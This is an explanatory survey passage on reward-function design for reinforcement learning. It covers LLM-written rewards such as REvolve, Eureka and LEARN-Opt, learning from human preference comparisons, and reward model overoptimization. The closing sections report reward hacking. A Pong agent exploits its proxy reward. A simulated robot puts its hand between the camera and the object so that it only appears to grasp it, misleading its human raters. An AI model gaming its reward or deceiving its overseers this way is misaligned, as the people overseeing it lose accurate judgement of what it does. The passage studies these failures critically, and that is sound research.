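A driving task can also have a simple F if it is narrow enough. *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (Han, Yang et al., 2024) applies a method much like Eureka to a simulated highway. A run succeeds if the car makes 40 decisions in a row without a collision.

The language model wrote reward functions over five rounds, using results such as collision rates as feedback. In most experiments, the model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Han and colleagues then tested the trained cars in three kinds of traffic, from three lanes with few vehicles to four lanes with twice the density, and ran 100 scenarios in each. The success rate was on average 22% higher than for cars trained with the reward that came with the simulator.

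This test avoids the problem of weights by counting only collisions. The language model was instructed to aim for safe and comfortable driving, but the success rate doesn't measure comfort, speed or distance. A car that stayed behind the slowest truck on the road could get a perfect score. If the simulator's own reward also encourages speed, as driving rewards usually do, comparing the two rewards on collisions alone favours the one written by the language model.

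The reward itself still contains weights. In one example, the language model gave 0.6 to avoiding collisions and 0.2 each to speed and lane position. With this F, the only evidence for those weights is that the trained car has few collisions, so the weight on speed could be quite wrong. The test is also too small to establish that a car is safe. By the 3/n rule, a car with no collisions in 100 scenarios could still have a collision rate of up to 3%.

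### Metrics written by a language model

Most later systems still depend on a human-written F. Gao and colleagues use one, and so does *R²E* (2026), which includes a baseline that gives a reward only when the robot completes the task. Both papers compare their systems with REvolve, Hazra and colleagues' method, but replace the human choices it relies on with automatic feedback. Their comparisons therefore do not test how well people work as the fitness function.

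Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, have the language model write the metric too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a plain-language description of the robot and its goal, without any simulator code. The model proposes a measure of success, then writes one program to calculate it and another to rank the trained policies. It does this three times. Each of the three resulting rankings counts as one vote for the reward function whose policy comes first, and the system selects the reward function by majority vote.

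The vote protects against an occasional bad metric, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of the three judges picks the better of two reward functions 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. All three judges come from the same language model and the same description, so they probably share some errors. LEARN-Opt also tests whether each program runs, but this test can't detect a program that runs and measures the wrong thing.

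To check the results, Cardenoso and Caarls wrote metrics for five tasks. These metrics are as short as Eureka's. For the two running robots, for example, the metric is average forward speed. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each task, with GPT-4.1 nano as the language model. Eureka used the hand-written metrics during its search, while LEARN-Opt never had access to them.

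LEARN-Opt's best reward out of ten beat the simulator's original reward on the pole-balancing, ant-running and cabinet-opening tasks. Eureka's best was slightly ahead on the drone and humanoid tasks, though mostly by less than the margin of error. LEARN-Opt's result is impressive given that it had to derive its own measure of success. But averaged over ten runs, both systems did worse than the original reward on every task.

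The difference between the best run and the average run matters because a user has to pick the best one. Cardenoso and Caarls report as best the reward that scored highest on their own metrics. A user with no such metric would have to rely on LEARN-Opt's judges for this choice too, and the experiment does not show how often the judges would choose correctly.

A model could also compare policies directly. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model that can interpret video could replace the person who comments on the humanoid. Cardenoso and Caarls describe an existing system, RL-VLM-F, in which a model picks the image in each pair that is closer to a written goal. These methods don't need a formula, but the designer still needs a way to check whether the model's choices are good.

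For each of the five tasks in Cardenoso and Caarls' experiment, a person could write the correct metric in one line and use it to check the model's. A model-written metric for driving would contain weights for comfort, speed and risk, and there is no trusted formula to compare them with. The most direct check would be to ask people which drive in a pair is better and measure how often the metric ranks the pair the same way.

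## REvolve: people's choices as the fitness function

People served as fitness functions long before language models existed. In *interactive evolutionary computation*, an evolutionary algorithm creates new designs by altering and combining the better ones, but a person decides which those are. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* covers applications from computer graphics and music to the fitting of hearing aids. Hearing aids suit the method because only the wearer knows how a setting sounds. The wearer listens to a handful of settings and picks the clearest, and the program produces the next handful from those.

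User fatigue is a major problem in this field. Evolutionary algorithms usually need many candidates, since most random changes make a design worse. A search with 20 candidates in each of 100 generations requires 2,000 judgments. A person who spends ten seconds on each needs about five and a half hours, and will probably judge the last ones less carefully than the first. Interactive searches therefore have to use small populations and few generations.

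REvolve, which Hazra and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, applies the same idea to reward functions. GPT-4 edits the functions, and Hazra and colleagues hoped its edits would be better than random ones, so that fewer candidates would be needed. Ten people share the judging. The system was tested on simulated driving, a running humanoid, and a robot hand that opens a door.

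### Breeding reward functions

A REvolve search goes through the following steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, using a description of the task and a list of the variables that the simulator can supply.
2. A learning algorithm trains one policy on each function.
3. People compare video clips of the policies, and an Elo calculation turns their choices into ratings.
4. REvolve stores the functions whose ratings are high enough.
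5. GPT-4 writes 16 new functions based on the stored ones, and the search returns to step 2.

Seven generations produce 112 reward functions and as many trained policies. About half of the new functions come from *mutation*, in which GPT-4 changes one component of an existing function. The rest come from *crossover*, in which GPT-4 combines components of two existing functions. In one example, the new function keeps one parent's speed and distance terms but replaces that parent's 1-point collision penalty with the other's 100-point penalty. Functions with higher ratings are more likely to become parents.

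Eureka keeps only the best function of each round and discards the other 15, so an excellent steering term is lost if its function also had a poor speed term. REvolve keeps any function rated at or above its group's average, so good parts of mediocre functions can survive. The 13 groups, called islands, breed separately and occasionally exchange members. This is meant to stop one early success from taking over the whole population. Since there are only 16 initial functions, most islands start with at most two members.

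In the driving task, a search that used both operations did better than one with crossover alone, and mutation alone did worst.

This rule would make the average fitness of an island rise steadily if the metric were fixed, but with Elo scores it does not guarantee the steady rise that Hazra and colleagues describe. The winner of an Elo comparison gains exactly the points that the loser gives up, so the average over all rated policies stays at the starting value of 1500 however well they drive. Stored policies also lose points when newer ones beat them.

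### Clips, choices and checkboxes

In each generation, ten volunteers each judge 20 pairs of clips, picking the better clip in each pair or calling a tie. Clips last 30 to 40 seconds.

That makes 200 comparisons per generation and 1,400 in all. Each comparison involves two policies, so a policy takes part in 25 on average. The 16 policies of one generation already form 120 pairs, and the raters also compare policies from different generations. Hazra and colleagues explain why comparisons across generations are needed with the example of the chess champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. Each dominated his own era, so only a match between them at their peaks could show who was stronger.

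Raters also tick boxes for aspects of the driving that they liked or disliked. REvolve turns the ticks into a short text and includes it when GPT-4 rewrites that function. In one case, the raters approved of a car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and turns, but not of its steering. The reward already had a bonus for smooth steering,

e^(−s / 0.1),

where s measures how much the last few steering commands varied. GPT-4 replaced it with

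e^(−(s / 0.1)²).

At s = 0.05, the bonus rises from 0.61 to 0.78, and at s = 0.2 it falls from 0.14 to 0.02. The new version reduces the bonus less for small corrections and more for swerving, which matches the goal given in GPT-4's output.

### Ratings of the finished policies

For the final evaluation, Hazra and colleagues recruited new raters to compare the best policy from each method. The driving comparison also included a person driving in the same simulated environment with a driving-simulator set-up. REvolve and Eureka each had a human-feedback version, which used people's choices and comments, and an automated version, which used a hand-written fitness function and training statistics.

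| Policy | Driving | REvolve's expected score against it (driving) | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | 48% | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | – | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automated | 1529 | 57% | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 61% | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automated | 1411 | 72% | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 74% | 1407 | 1415 |

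The percentages follow from the Elo formula, which counts a tie as half a win. An expected score of 74% could therefore mean 74 wins and 26 losses in 100 comparisons, or 48 wins and 52 ties.

The human driver's 11-point lead over REvolve's car means very little. When one policy beats another with the same rating, each rating moves by 16 points, so one more comparison could have put the car ahead.

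The larger gaps are uncertain too, and the paper reports neither margins of error nor the number of comparisons behind the ratings. With K fixed at 32, Elo ratings keep shifting with each new result, however many there are. If two policies were equally good, there were no ties, and the ratings were calculated in one pass through a long list of results, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 75 points. Ties would reduce this, as would averaging the ratings over several orderings of the results. By that rough standard, REvolve's lead over the expert's reward and over automated Eureka is probably real, but its 46-point lead over its own automated version could easily be chance.

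The gaps between policies differ widely between an earlier version of the paper by Hazra and colleagues and the final one, but the order of the policies is the same. In the earlier version, the human driver led REvolve by 61 points instead of 11, and REvolve led its automated version by 16 instead of 46. In the final version, human feedback beats automated feedback in all six comparisons (two search methods on three tasks), and REvolve's search beats Eureka's in all six as well. These comparisons are not independent, because they share policies and raters, but the direction of both effects is more convincing than their size.

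The final raters used the same interface as the raters who guided the search. This gives the human-feedback versions an advantage similar to the one Eureka had when Ma and colleagues evaluated it with the same metric that had guided its search. The results therefore need a different kind of check, which the paper provides.

### The hand-written driving score

REvolve is appealing because nobody has to write a fitness function. In their conference slides, Hazra and colleagues list one as "required" for Eureka and "not required" for REvolve. They still wrote one for driving, which they used to run the automated versions, tune the expert's reward, and plot the progress of every method, including the human-guided ones. They could not plot progress in Elo points because ratings from separate searches would not have been comparable.

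The score, as Hazra and colleagues define it, is −1 for a collision. Otherwise, as long as speed and position stay within wide limits, it is

F = (speed score + distance score) / 2.

The speed score is 1 between 8 and 11.5 metres per second (about 29 to 41 km/h) and lower outside that range. The distance score is 1 if the car is within half a metre of its waypoint, a point on the intended path, and falls as the car gets further away. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, three-quarters of a metre off its path, gets 1 for speed and 0.5 for distance, so F = 0.75.

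This formula leaves out most of what people care about in a drive:

- It has no term for jerky steering.
- A near miss costs nothing if the car keeps to its path.
- Every collision costs the same, whatever the car hits and however fast.
- Traffic lights, right of way and the comfort of passengers do not count.
- A car that slows to a crawl for an animal in the road loses points.

The simulated task is also simpler than real driving. The car has no destination and only has to keep going for 1,000 time steps. It chooses among 33 steering angles and can switch the throttle on or off, but has no separate brake command.

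In the earlier version of the paper, the human-guided car also had the higher score on the formula. Because the formula misses so much, it could have given a lower score to a car that drove better. Ma and colleagues found something like this with their humanoid, which most viewers preferred although it was slower.

| Policy | Hand-written score |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.90 |
| REvolve, human feedback | 0.84 |
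| REvolve, automated | 0.81 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 0.72 |
| Eureka, automated | 0.70 |
| Expert's reward | 0.65 |

This order matches the raters' ranking. The match supports the claim that people can guide a search well, since the human-guided versions do better on a measure that wasn't used to select them. But it weakens the argument that driving needs human judgment because nobody can write a good metric. In this simulator, a formula with two terms and a collision penalty would have ranked the six policies as the raters did. To show that human judgment is necessary, an experiment would need policies that raters, for good reasons, rank differently from the formula.

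The same thing happened in the other two tasks. The humanoid's hand-written score is its average forward speed, provided it stays upright for the whole run. The best reward from the human-guided search produced a speed of 5.67, against 4.71 for the search that selected for speed directly. The robot hand earns a higher score for opening a door faster, and it scored 0.81 with the human-guided search and 0.64 with the search that selected for the score directly.

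### Choices, comments and search

The search guided by people scores higher on F than the search guided by F. Selecting by F gives the highest-scoring policy in any given set, so the human-guided search must have had better policies to pick from. Perhaps the comments helped GPT-4 write better functions, or people kept functions that scored poorly at first but had useful parts. The difference could also be luck, because the earlier version of the paper used one random seed (one run from one random starting point) and the final version used two.

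The experiments cannot separate these explanations. In the human-guided versions, people's choices replaced F and their comments were added to the prompt, while GPT-4 continued to receive the training statistics. Separating the effects would take two more experiments, one using people's choices without their comments, and one using F for selection but still passing on the comments. If the second did as well as the full system, people would be useful mainly for their comments, and their choices would add little. Until someone runs these experiments, the results support human feedback as a whole, but only weakly support pairwise choice as a fitness function.

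For driving, the search method mattered more than the type of feedback. On the hand-written score, switching from automated to human feedback added 0.03 for REvolve and 0.02 for Eureka, while switching from Eureka's search to REvolve's added 0.12 with human feedback and 0.11 with automated feedback. The pattern was similar but weaker in the final Elo ratings, where human feedback added 46 and 88 points and REvolve's search added 76 and 118. For the humanoid, feedback mattered more, with human feedback adding 72 and 123 points and REvolve's search adding 29 and 80. Hazra and colleagues suggest that automated feedback helped more in driving because it covers collisions, speed and distance, while the humanoid's covers only speed.

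The standard for good driving came from the task description given to GPT-4 as well as from people. The description asked for a car that does not crash, drives smoothly, keeps between 9 and 10.5 metres per second, avoids standing still, and stays near the centre of the road. F also measures speed, position and collisions. The description set the target speed and road position before the raters chose among cars trained on GPT-4's versions of those instructions.

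The expert's reward is a weak baseline. It is a weighted sum of terms for position, smoothness, speed and distance to obstacles. Hazra and colleagues chose the weights based on how well the resulting car scored on F. They describe this as an exhaustive grid search, but their table lists only 17 combinations, with scores from 0.256 to 0.653. REvolve and Eureka each had 112 attempts in the final experiments and could change the formulas as well as the weights.

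### Reading the winning reward

REvolve's rewards are short programs, so anyone can read them. Hazra and colleagues consider this an important safety advantage over a neural network trained to predict people's preferences, because the network's workings are hidden. The best driving reward, as they print it, shows that they are right, but also that people's choices can leave serious faults in a reward.

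The function gives up to 2 points for speed, 1 for staying near the centre of the road and 0.5 for smooth steering, then limits the total to between −1 and 1. Between 9 and 10.5 metres per second, the speed term alone gives at least 1.5 points, so the total is at its maximum. At the recommended speed, a car that weaves across the road therefore earns as much per step as one that steers smoothly down the middle. Position and steering affect the reward only when the car is going too fast or too slow.

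The limit also removes most of the collision penalty. The code deducts 100 points for a crash and 10 for moving slower than 4.5 metres per second, but after the limit each deduction is 1 point. A crash ends the run, so it is penalised only once, but a slow car can lose a point at every step.

This makes Knox and colleagues' parked-car test easy to apply. A car that drives at the right speed for 500 steps and then crashes scores 500 − 1 = 499. A car that stays parked for 1,000 steps scores −1,000. If the simulator ends a run when the car stays too slow, the parked car loses fewer points, but its score is still negative. The top reward function after seven generations of human feedback therefore fails the test, as did most of the published rewards that Knox and colleagues checked.

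It also has the fault that Abouelazm and colleagues describe, where a blocked car can do better by crashing than by waiting. Hazra and colleagues trained the cars with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose that a car has to wait for T steps and can then drive at full reward for a long time. Waiting is worth about

100 × (2 × 0.99ᵀ − 1),

and crashing at once is worth −1. The two are equal when T is about 70, so with a longer wait the car does better by hitting the obstacle.

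The best function from the automated search has a similar problem. It gives a full point for 20 metres of clear road ahead, which is as far as the sensor reaches, and it also caps the total at 1. On an open road, any speed above 4.5 metres per second earns the maximum, no matter how the car steers.

The cars trained on these functions still drove fairly well. A crash ends the run and all further reward, so the functions favour avoiding one whenever the car can keep moving. Raters saw only the resulting behaviour, so they couldn't know that the smoothness term was mostly inactive or that a long enough wait would make a crash worthwhile. They would have seen the second fault only if a car got stuck during a clip. The faults could show up when someone trains a new policy on the same function in a place with more traffic.

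### Two unfamiliar environments

Hazra and colleagues trained policies from scratch on the best reward functions in two other simulated environments. The first had marked lanes, a different landscape and similar traffic, and runs could last up to 1,500 steps. The second had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring around the learner, and runs could last up to 1,000 steps.

| Driver | New landscape: score F | Steps driven | Heavier traffic: score F | Steps driven |
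|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| REvolve's reward | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Eureka's reward | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Expert's reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |

REvolve's reward performed best of the three in both environments. In the new landscape, its car lasted about three-quarters of the maximum number of steps. In heavier traffic, it lasted 135 steps out of 1,000 on average, while the human driver completed every run. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's vision system sometimes fails to detect oncoming vehicles, in which case changing the reward would not fully solve the problem.

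These results also expose a weakness of F that the main experiment did not. In heavier traffic, REvolve's car scores 0.68, which is 91% of the human driver's 0.75, but it drives only 13.5% as far. A designer who saw only the scores would think the car was nearly as good as a person. F evidently measures how well the car keeps its speed and position while it is moving, and gives little weight to how soon the run ends. The human driver probably lost points for slowing down around other cars.

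Human raters would presumably notice such an early failure if the clip included it. Unfortunately, the paper reports no human ratings for these two environments, even though people's judgment and the formula seem most likely to differ in heavy traffic.

### Viewing time and computing time

REvolve requires quite modest viewing time, although *R²E* criticises its "costly human feedback". If each clip lasts 35 seconds and raters watch the two clips in a pair one after the other, 1,400 comparisons take about 27 hours in total. Each rater spends 23 minutes per generation, short enough that fatigue is a minor concern. Showing the clips side by side would halve these times.

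Training takes far longer than viewing. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so a full search takes about two weeks, or 5,600 processor-hours. That is roughly 200 processor-hours for every hour of viewing. The automated version of REvolve needs just as much training, so removing the raters would save very little of the total time. Recruiting ten people seven times, about two days apart, may be more trouble than the viewing itself.

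A larger search would change the balance. REvolve uses 12.5 comparisons for each reward function. Gao and colleagues tested up to 512 functions on their harder robot tasks, which at that rate would require 6,400 judgments and about 124 hours of viewing. Halving the margin of error in the ratings takes about four times as many comparisons, provided that the rating method uses all of them together, as a Bradley-Terry fit does.

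Hazra and colleagues could have improved their ratings without collecting more comparisons by fitting that model to the 1,400 results they already had. They recalculate all ratings from the existing comparisons at the end of each generation.

### Later tests and successors

Gao and colleagues compared the automated version of REvolve with Eureka on seven simulated robot tasks, using 80 reward functions for each method. On a score normalised so that the expert's reward gets 1, REvolve averaged 0.67 and Eureka 0.63 with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o, the averages were 2.03 and 2.00. REvolve did clearly worse than Eureka with GPT-4o at turning an object in the Shadow hand, reaching 9.02 targets in a row compared with Eureka's 12.27.

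These differences are much smaller than the advantage Hazra and colleagues found for their search. Gao and colleagues were presenting a competing method, which outperformed both REvolve and Eureka, and they used their own implementation of REvolve on different tasks, none of them driving. Even so, their results cast some doubt on how much REvolve's evolutionary search improves on Eureka's simpler one.

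Other recent work has also relied on automatic feedback. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward functions for robot navigation, starting from a simple function with a bonus for success, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance to the goal. A language model then changes the components and weights based on each function's measured performance. *MLREF* (2026), which reuses parts of earlier reward functions, follows Eureka's set-up on 17 robot tasks and reports comparisons with Eureka and with Gao and colleagues' system, but not with REvolve. Robot tasks like these mostly have a usable test for success, so their designers have little reason to use human judgment. The case for human raters would be stronger on a task without such a test, and a good first step would be to repeat the driving experiment with more seeds, heavier traffic and separate trials of choices and comments.

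## Simulated robot skills taught by comparison alone

REvolve used human raters, but Hazra and colleagues also wrote a driving score, which ranked the finished policies in the same order as the raters did. Two other projects each taught a simulated robot a skill for which nobody had written a metric. One taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using a neural network that learned to predict people's choices and then served as the reward function. The other taught a humanoid to jump like a person by giving people's choices to a language model, which wrote new reward functions.

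### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The backflip comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy moves the robot, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of 1.5-second clips of the robot and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
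3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from all the answers so far to predict the person's choices.

For simulated robots, the reward model is tiny, with two layers of 64 units. Its input is the robot's state and action at one time step, and its output is a single number, the predicted reward. Write R₁ and R₂ for the sums of these numbers over two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

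P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with e^R as the strength of a clip. An Elo rating applies only to a policy that people have compared with others. A reward model scores single moments, so it can also score movements no one has watched.

Training the reward model means making the recorded answers as probable as possible. The loss to minimise is

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)],

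where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. A tie sets both to 0.5, and the program discards "can't tell" answers. Suppose R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, so P is 0.73. If the person chose the first clip, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss, and if they chose the second, it adds 1.31. As in the Elo rule, the size of the correction depends on how surprising the answer was. But a correction to the network also changes its scores for similar moments in other clips, which is how a few hundred answers can cover a whole skill.

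People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. A single wrong answer can then add at most about 3 to the loss, so it can't distort the network much.

To choose useful questions, the method trains three reward models on different samples of the answers and shows the person the pairs on which the models disagree most. In later tests, choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks, so it is probably not essential. A quarter of the comparisons come from an untrained policy, and the rest are collected throughout training at a decreasing rate.

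The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The 900 pairs contain 45 minutes of video, so the person judged about 1% of the practice, while the reward model scored all of it. After training, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the move.

### The hand-written backflip

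The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand:

backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward sliding).

A robot trained on this formula does flip, but OpenAI considers its flip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. The formula has no term for landing upright or for anything else that might make a flip look good. Someone also had to choose its three weights.

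This comparison is informal. The researchers judged the clips themselves, and apparently also judged the elegance of the two results. Unlike in Eureka and REvolve, no outside raters voted on the two robots. Another two hours of work might also have improved the formula.

A backflip can also be partly measured. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compared several training methods on the same task by counting flips and by adding up the hand-written reward. But both numbers mainly measure how much a robot flips, while OpenAI's complaint about its own formula was about how the flips looked.

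The more rigorous evidence comes from eight simulated robot tasks with a known reward. Christiano and colleagues hid that reward from the learning algorithm and used it only to check the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. On a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than error-free comparisons computed from the true reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be helpful reward shaping.

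### A jump chosen from 36 videos

The humanoid jump comes from *ICPL* (in-context preference learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024). "In-context" means the language model learns from examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. The model writes six reward functions, and a learning algorithm trains one policy on each. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the reward functions for those two policies, statistics from their training, and a description of how the winning function has changed from round to round. It then writes six more reward functions.

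The loop resembles Eureka's, except that a person's pick replaces the fitness function. To compare the human effort with that of other methods, Yu and colleagues convert picks into pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of K videos takes K − 1 comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes K − 2. After N rounds, choosing among the winners takes N − 1 more, so the total is

Q = N(2K − 3) + (N − 1) = 2N(K − 1) − 1.

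With six videos and five rounds, Q is 49. The jump took six rounds, which makes 59.

The task was to make a humanoid jump "like a real human". The most common result was a trick that Yu and colleagues call the leg-lift jump, where the robot raises one leg, pushes off with the other, and lowers the first to stay in the air longer. This jump would have passed any metric based on height off the ground. The volunteer who guided the search rejected it in the first round and picked a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the last two rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off.

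Twenty other volunteers then compared this jump with the best one from a search without feedback, and 17 preferred the guided version. If viewers had no preference, a result at least that favourable to the guided jump would occur about once in 800 such votes. The guided jump won even though a volunteer had picked the unguided one from 180 videos, five times as many as the guided search produced. But the vote does not show how often the method works, because it compared only one video from each search, and the guided one came from a trial that Yu and colleagues present as a success.

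As with Eureka and REvolve, the winning code does not quite match its comments. One term is meant to encourage the robot to extend and contract its legs. In the fifth round, this term is highest when the knees and ankles stay exactly at their neutral angles, yet the robot that the volunteer picked bent both legs. Because the volunteer judged the robot's behaviour, this error did not mislead them, at least as long as the other terms outweighed it.

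### Where the saving in comparisons comes from

Yu and colleagues claim that their method needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than a reward model. They tested it on robot tasks with known scores, using both simulated choices and real volunteers. The table includes PEBBLE, a later method that trains a reward model on comparisons. All numbers are task scores from the best of five runs, and higher is better.

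| Task | Reward model (PEBBLE), 15,000 simulated choices | Language model, no feedback | Language model, 49 simulated choices | Language model, 49 human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hovers | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| "Ant" runs | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid runs | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand turns an object | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand turns an object | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

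Without any human choices, the language model scores higher than the reward model on every task. It is given the task description and part of the simulator's code, while the reward model starts with no information about the task. Human choices then improve the ant's score by 19% and the Shadow hand's by 13%, but the humanoid's and the Allegro hand's by only about 1%. Most of these gains are within the variation between runs. The method therefore needs few comparisons mainly because the language model starts with good knowledge of what running or turning an object involves.

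The human choices carried little information. There are 30 ways to pick a best and a worst video from six, so each round supplies at most 4.9 bits. The whole jump, including the final pick, took about 32 bits of human feedback, compared with up to 900 for the backflip. For a skill that is hard to describe in words, or that the language model knows little about, the choices would have to supply more of the information, and 59 comparisons might be far too few.

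### Permanent reward models and repeated human judgment

The two projects differ in what people watch and in what happens to their answers.

| | Backflip | Humanoid jump |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | 1.5-second clips of a policy in training | Videos of finished policies |
| Comparisons | 900 | 59 |
| Policies trained | 1 | 36 |
| What the policy learns from | A neural network | A short program |
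| Delay between answers | Seconds | Several hours between rounds |
| Who judged the result | The researchers | 20 volunteers |

A reward model can score millions of time steps, which makes it practical to train a policy on human judgment from the start. Without the model, a person would have to watch days of aimless movement. But the learning algorithm may find movements that the model scores too highly, and the error persists unless a person happens to judge those movements and the model is then trained on that judgment.

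Yu and colleagues' method has no lasting model of the rater for a policy to exploit. A policy can still exploit the program it trains on, as the leg-lift jump probably did, but a person then watches the finished behaviour and can reject it. The method is slow. Each experiment with volunteers took two to three days, nearly all of it spent waiting for training to finish. The person also can't influence a training run while it is under way, so if all six policies are bad, they can only choose the least bad one or wait for another round of training.

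Choices between clips of equal length also can't determine a constant added to every predicted reward, because it raises R₁ and R₂ equally. This matters for driving because whether a blocked car should wait or crash can depend on the constant. If waiting earns −1 per second and a crash ends the run with a loss of 50, the car does better to crash than to wait for more than 50 seconds. Adding 2 to the reward for every second makes waiting earn +1 per second, so the car should wait forever, but the model still predicts the same choices between clips that don't show the end of a run.

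Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all runs the same length and penalizing states that would normally have ended a run. They did so mainly because an early ending would have given the robot a hint about the task. A driving simulator could do the same, but someone would have to decide what a crashed car does for the rest of its run, or ask people to directly compare crashes with long waits.

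### The claim that reward models need far more data

Hazra and colleagues argue for REvolve over a reward model partly because it needs less data. They contrast its 1,400 comparisons with the "massive amounts" of data a reward model would require, citing a video-classification network trained on 650,000 clips as a reference. They do not cite a count from any system that learned from comparisons. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons, about a third fewer than REvolve used, and 45 minutes of clips, compared with roughly 27 hours for REvolve.

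They assume that the reward model has to interpret video because the raters see video. The backflip's reward model instead used the robot's own measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. A driving simulator provides similar measurements, which REvolve's reward functions already use, so a reward model for the same task could use speed, road position and distance to obstacles.

Christiano and colleagues trained an agent in Enduro, an Atari racing game, to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. Its reward model received only small greyscale images of the screen. About 1,300 comparisons were enough for the agent to stay almost exactly level for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this. Enduro is a much simpler form of driving than REvolve's task, but the result shows that a reward model can learn from images without hundreds of thousands of examples.

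Other evidence is more favourable to Hazra and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each ordinary Atari game and still fell short of training on the true reward in several. Yu and colleagues cite a button-pressing task that took over 10,000, and PEBBLE failed on both robot hands with 15,000. The number needed evidently depends on the task, and a reward model for realistic driving may well need more than 1,400 comparisons. The claim remains a guess until someone trains such a model on REvolve's task. REvolve's other advantage, that people can read its reward functions, doesn't depend on that claim.

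### Rising scores and falling quality

A reward model is a proxy for the preferences of the people who trained it, so an agent can score well on it without doing what they want, an example of Goodhart's law. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem in tests where a program used the true reward to answer all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

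*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models that answer written requests. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model compared pairs of answers instead, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and tracked its score from the gold model. The score from the small model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

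They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where the constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score is back to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and all the improvement is gone by 7.4.

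Fresh comparisons are the main remedy. Suppose people supply new answers k times during training, and each new reward model covers an equal share of the distance. The gold score at the end is then

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

In the example, training to d = 7.4 with one reward model gains nothing, but replacing the model halfway gives a gold score of 2.56, nearly twice the single model's peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this calculation assumes α and β stay the same from round to round, and that it must fail when k gets very large. The Pong experiment supports the general conclusion because agents did better when new comparisons kept arriving during training, although a program supplied the answers.

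More data also helps. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in these experiments were hardly better than chance, whatever their size, and above that they all improved. That threshold applies to language tasks, and the backflip was taught with far fewer comparisons. Designers still can't calculate how many comparisons would delay the decline by a given amount. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for it.

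Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem by itself. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in them, using GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones. The same formula also fitted the results well. Yu and colleagues' method is protected because a person looks at each new policy, but only to the extent that the person can see what the policy is doing.

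### What raters can't see

OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters' choices were reasonable given what they saw, and a perfect reward model would have learned the same mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention this robot as an example of an error left out of their experiments, which treat the gold model's choices as correct by definition.

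OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. A second camera might also have worked. But even a clearer video doesn't show everything that matters. The standard scores for Christiano and colleagues' robots deduct points for using a lot of force, and the researchers removed those deductions because viewers can't see force in a video. Viewers couldn't see a car's fuel consumption or brake wear in a video either.

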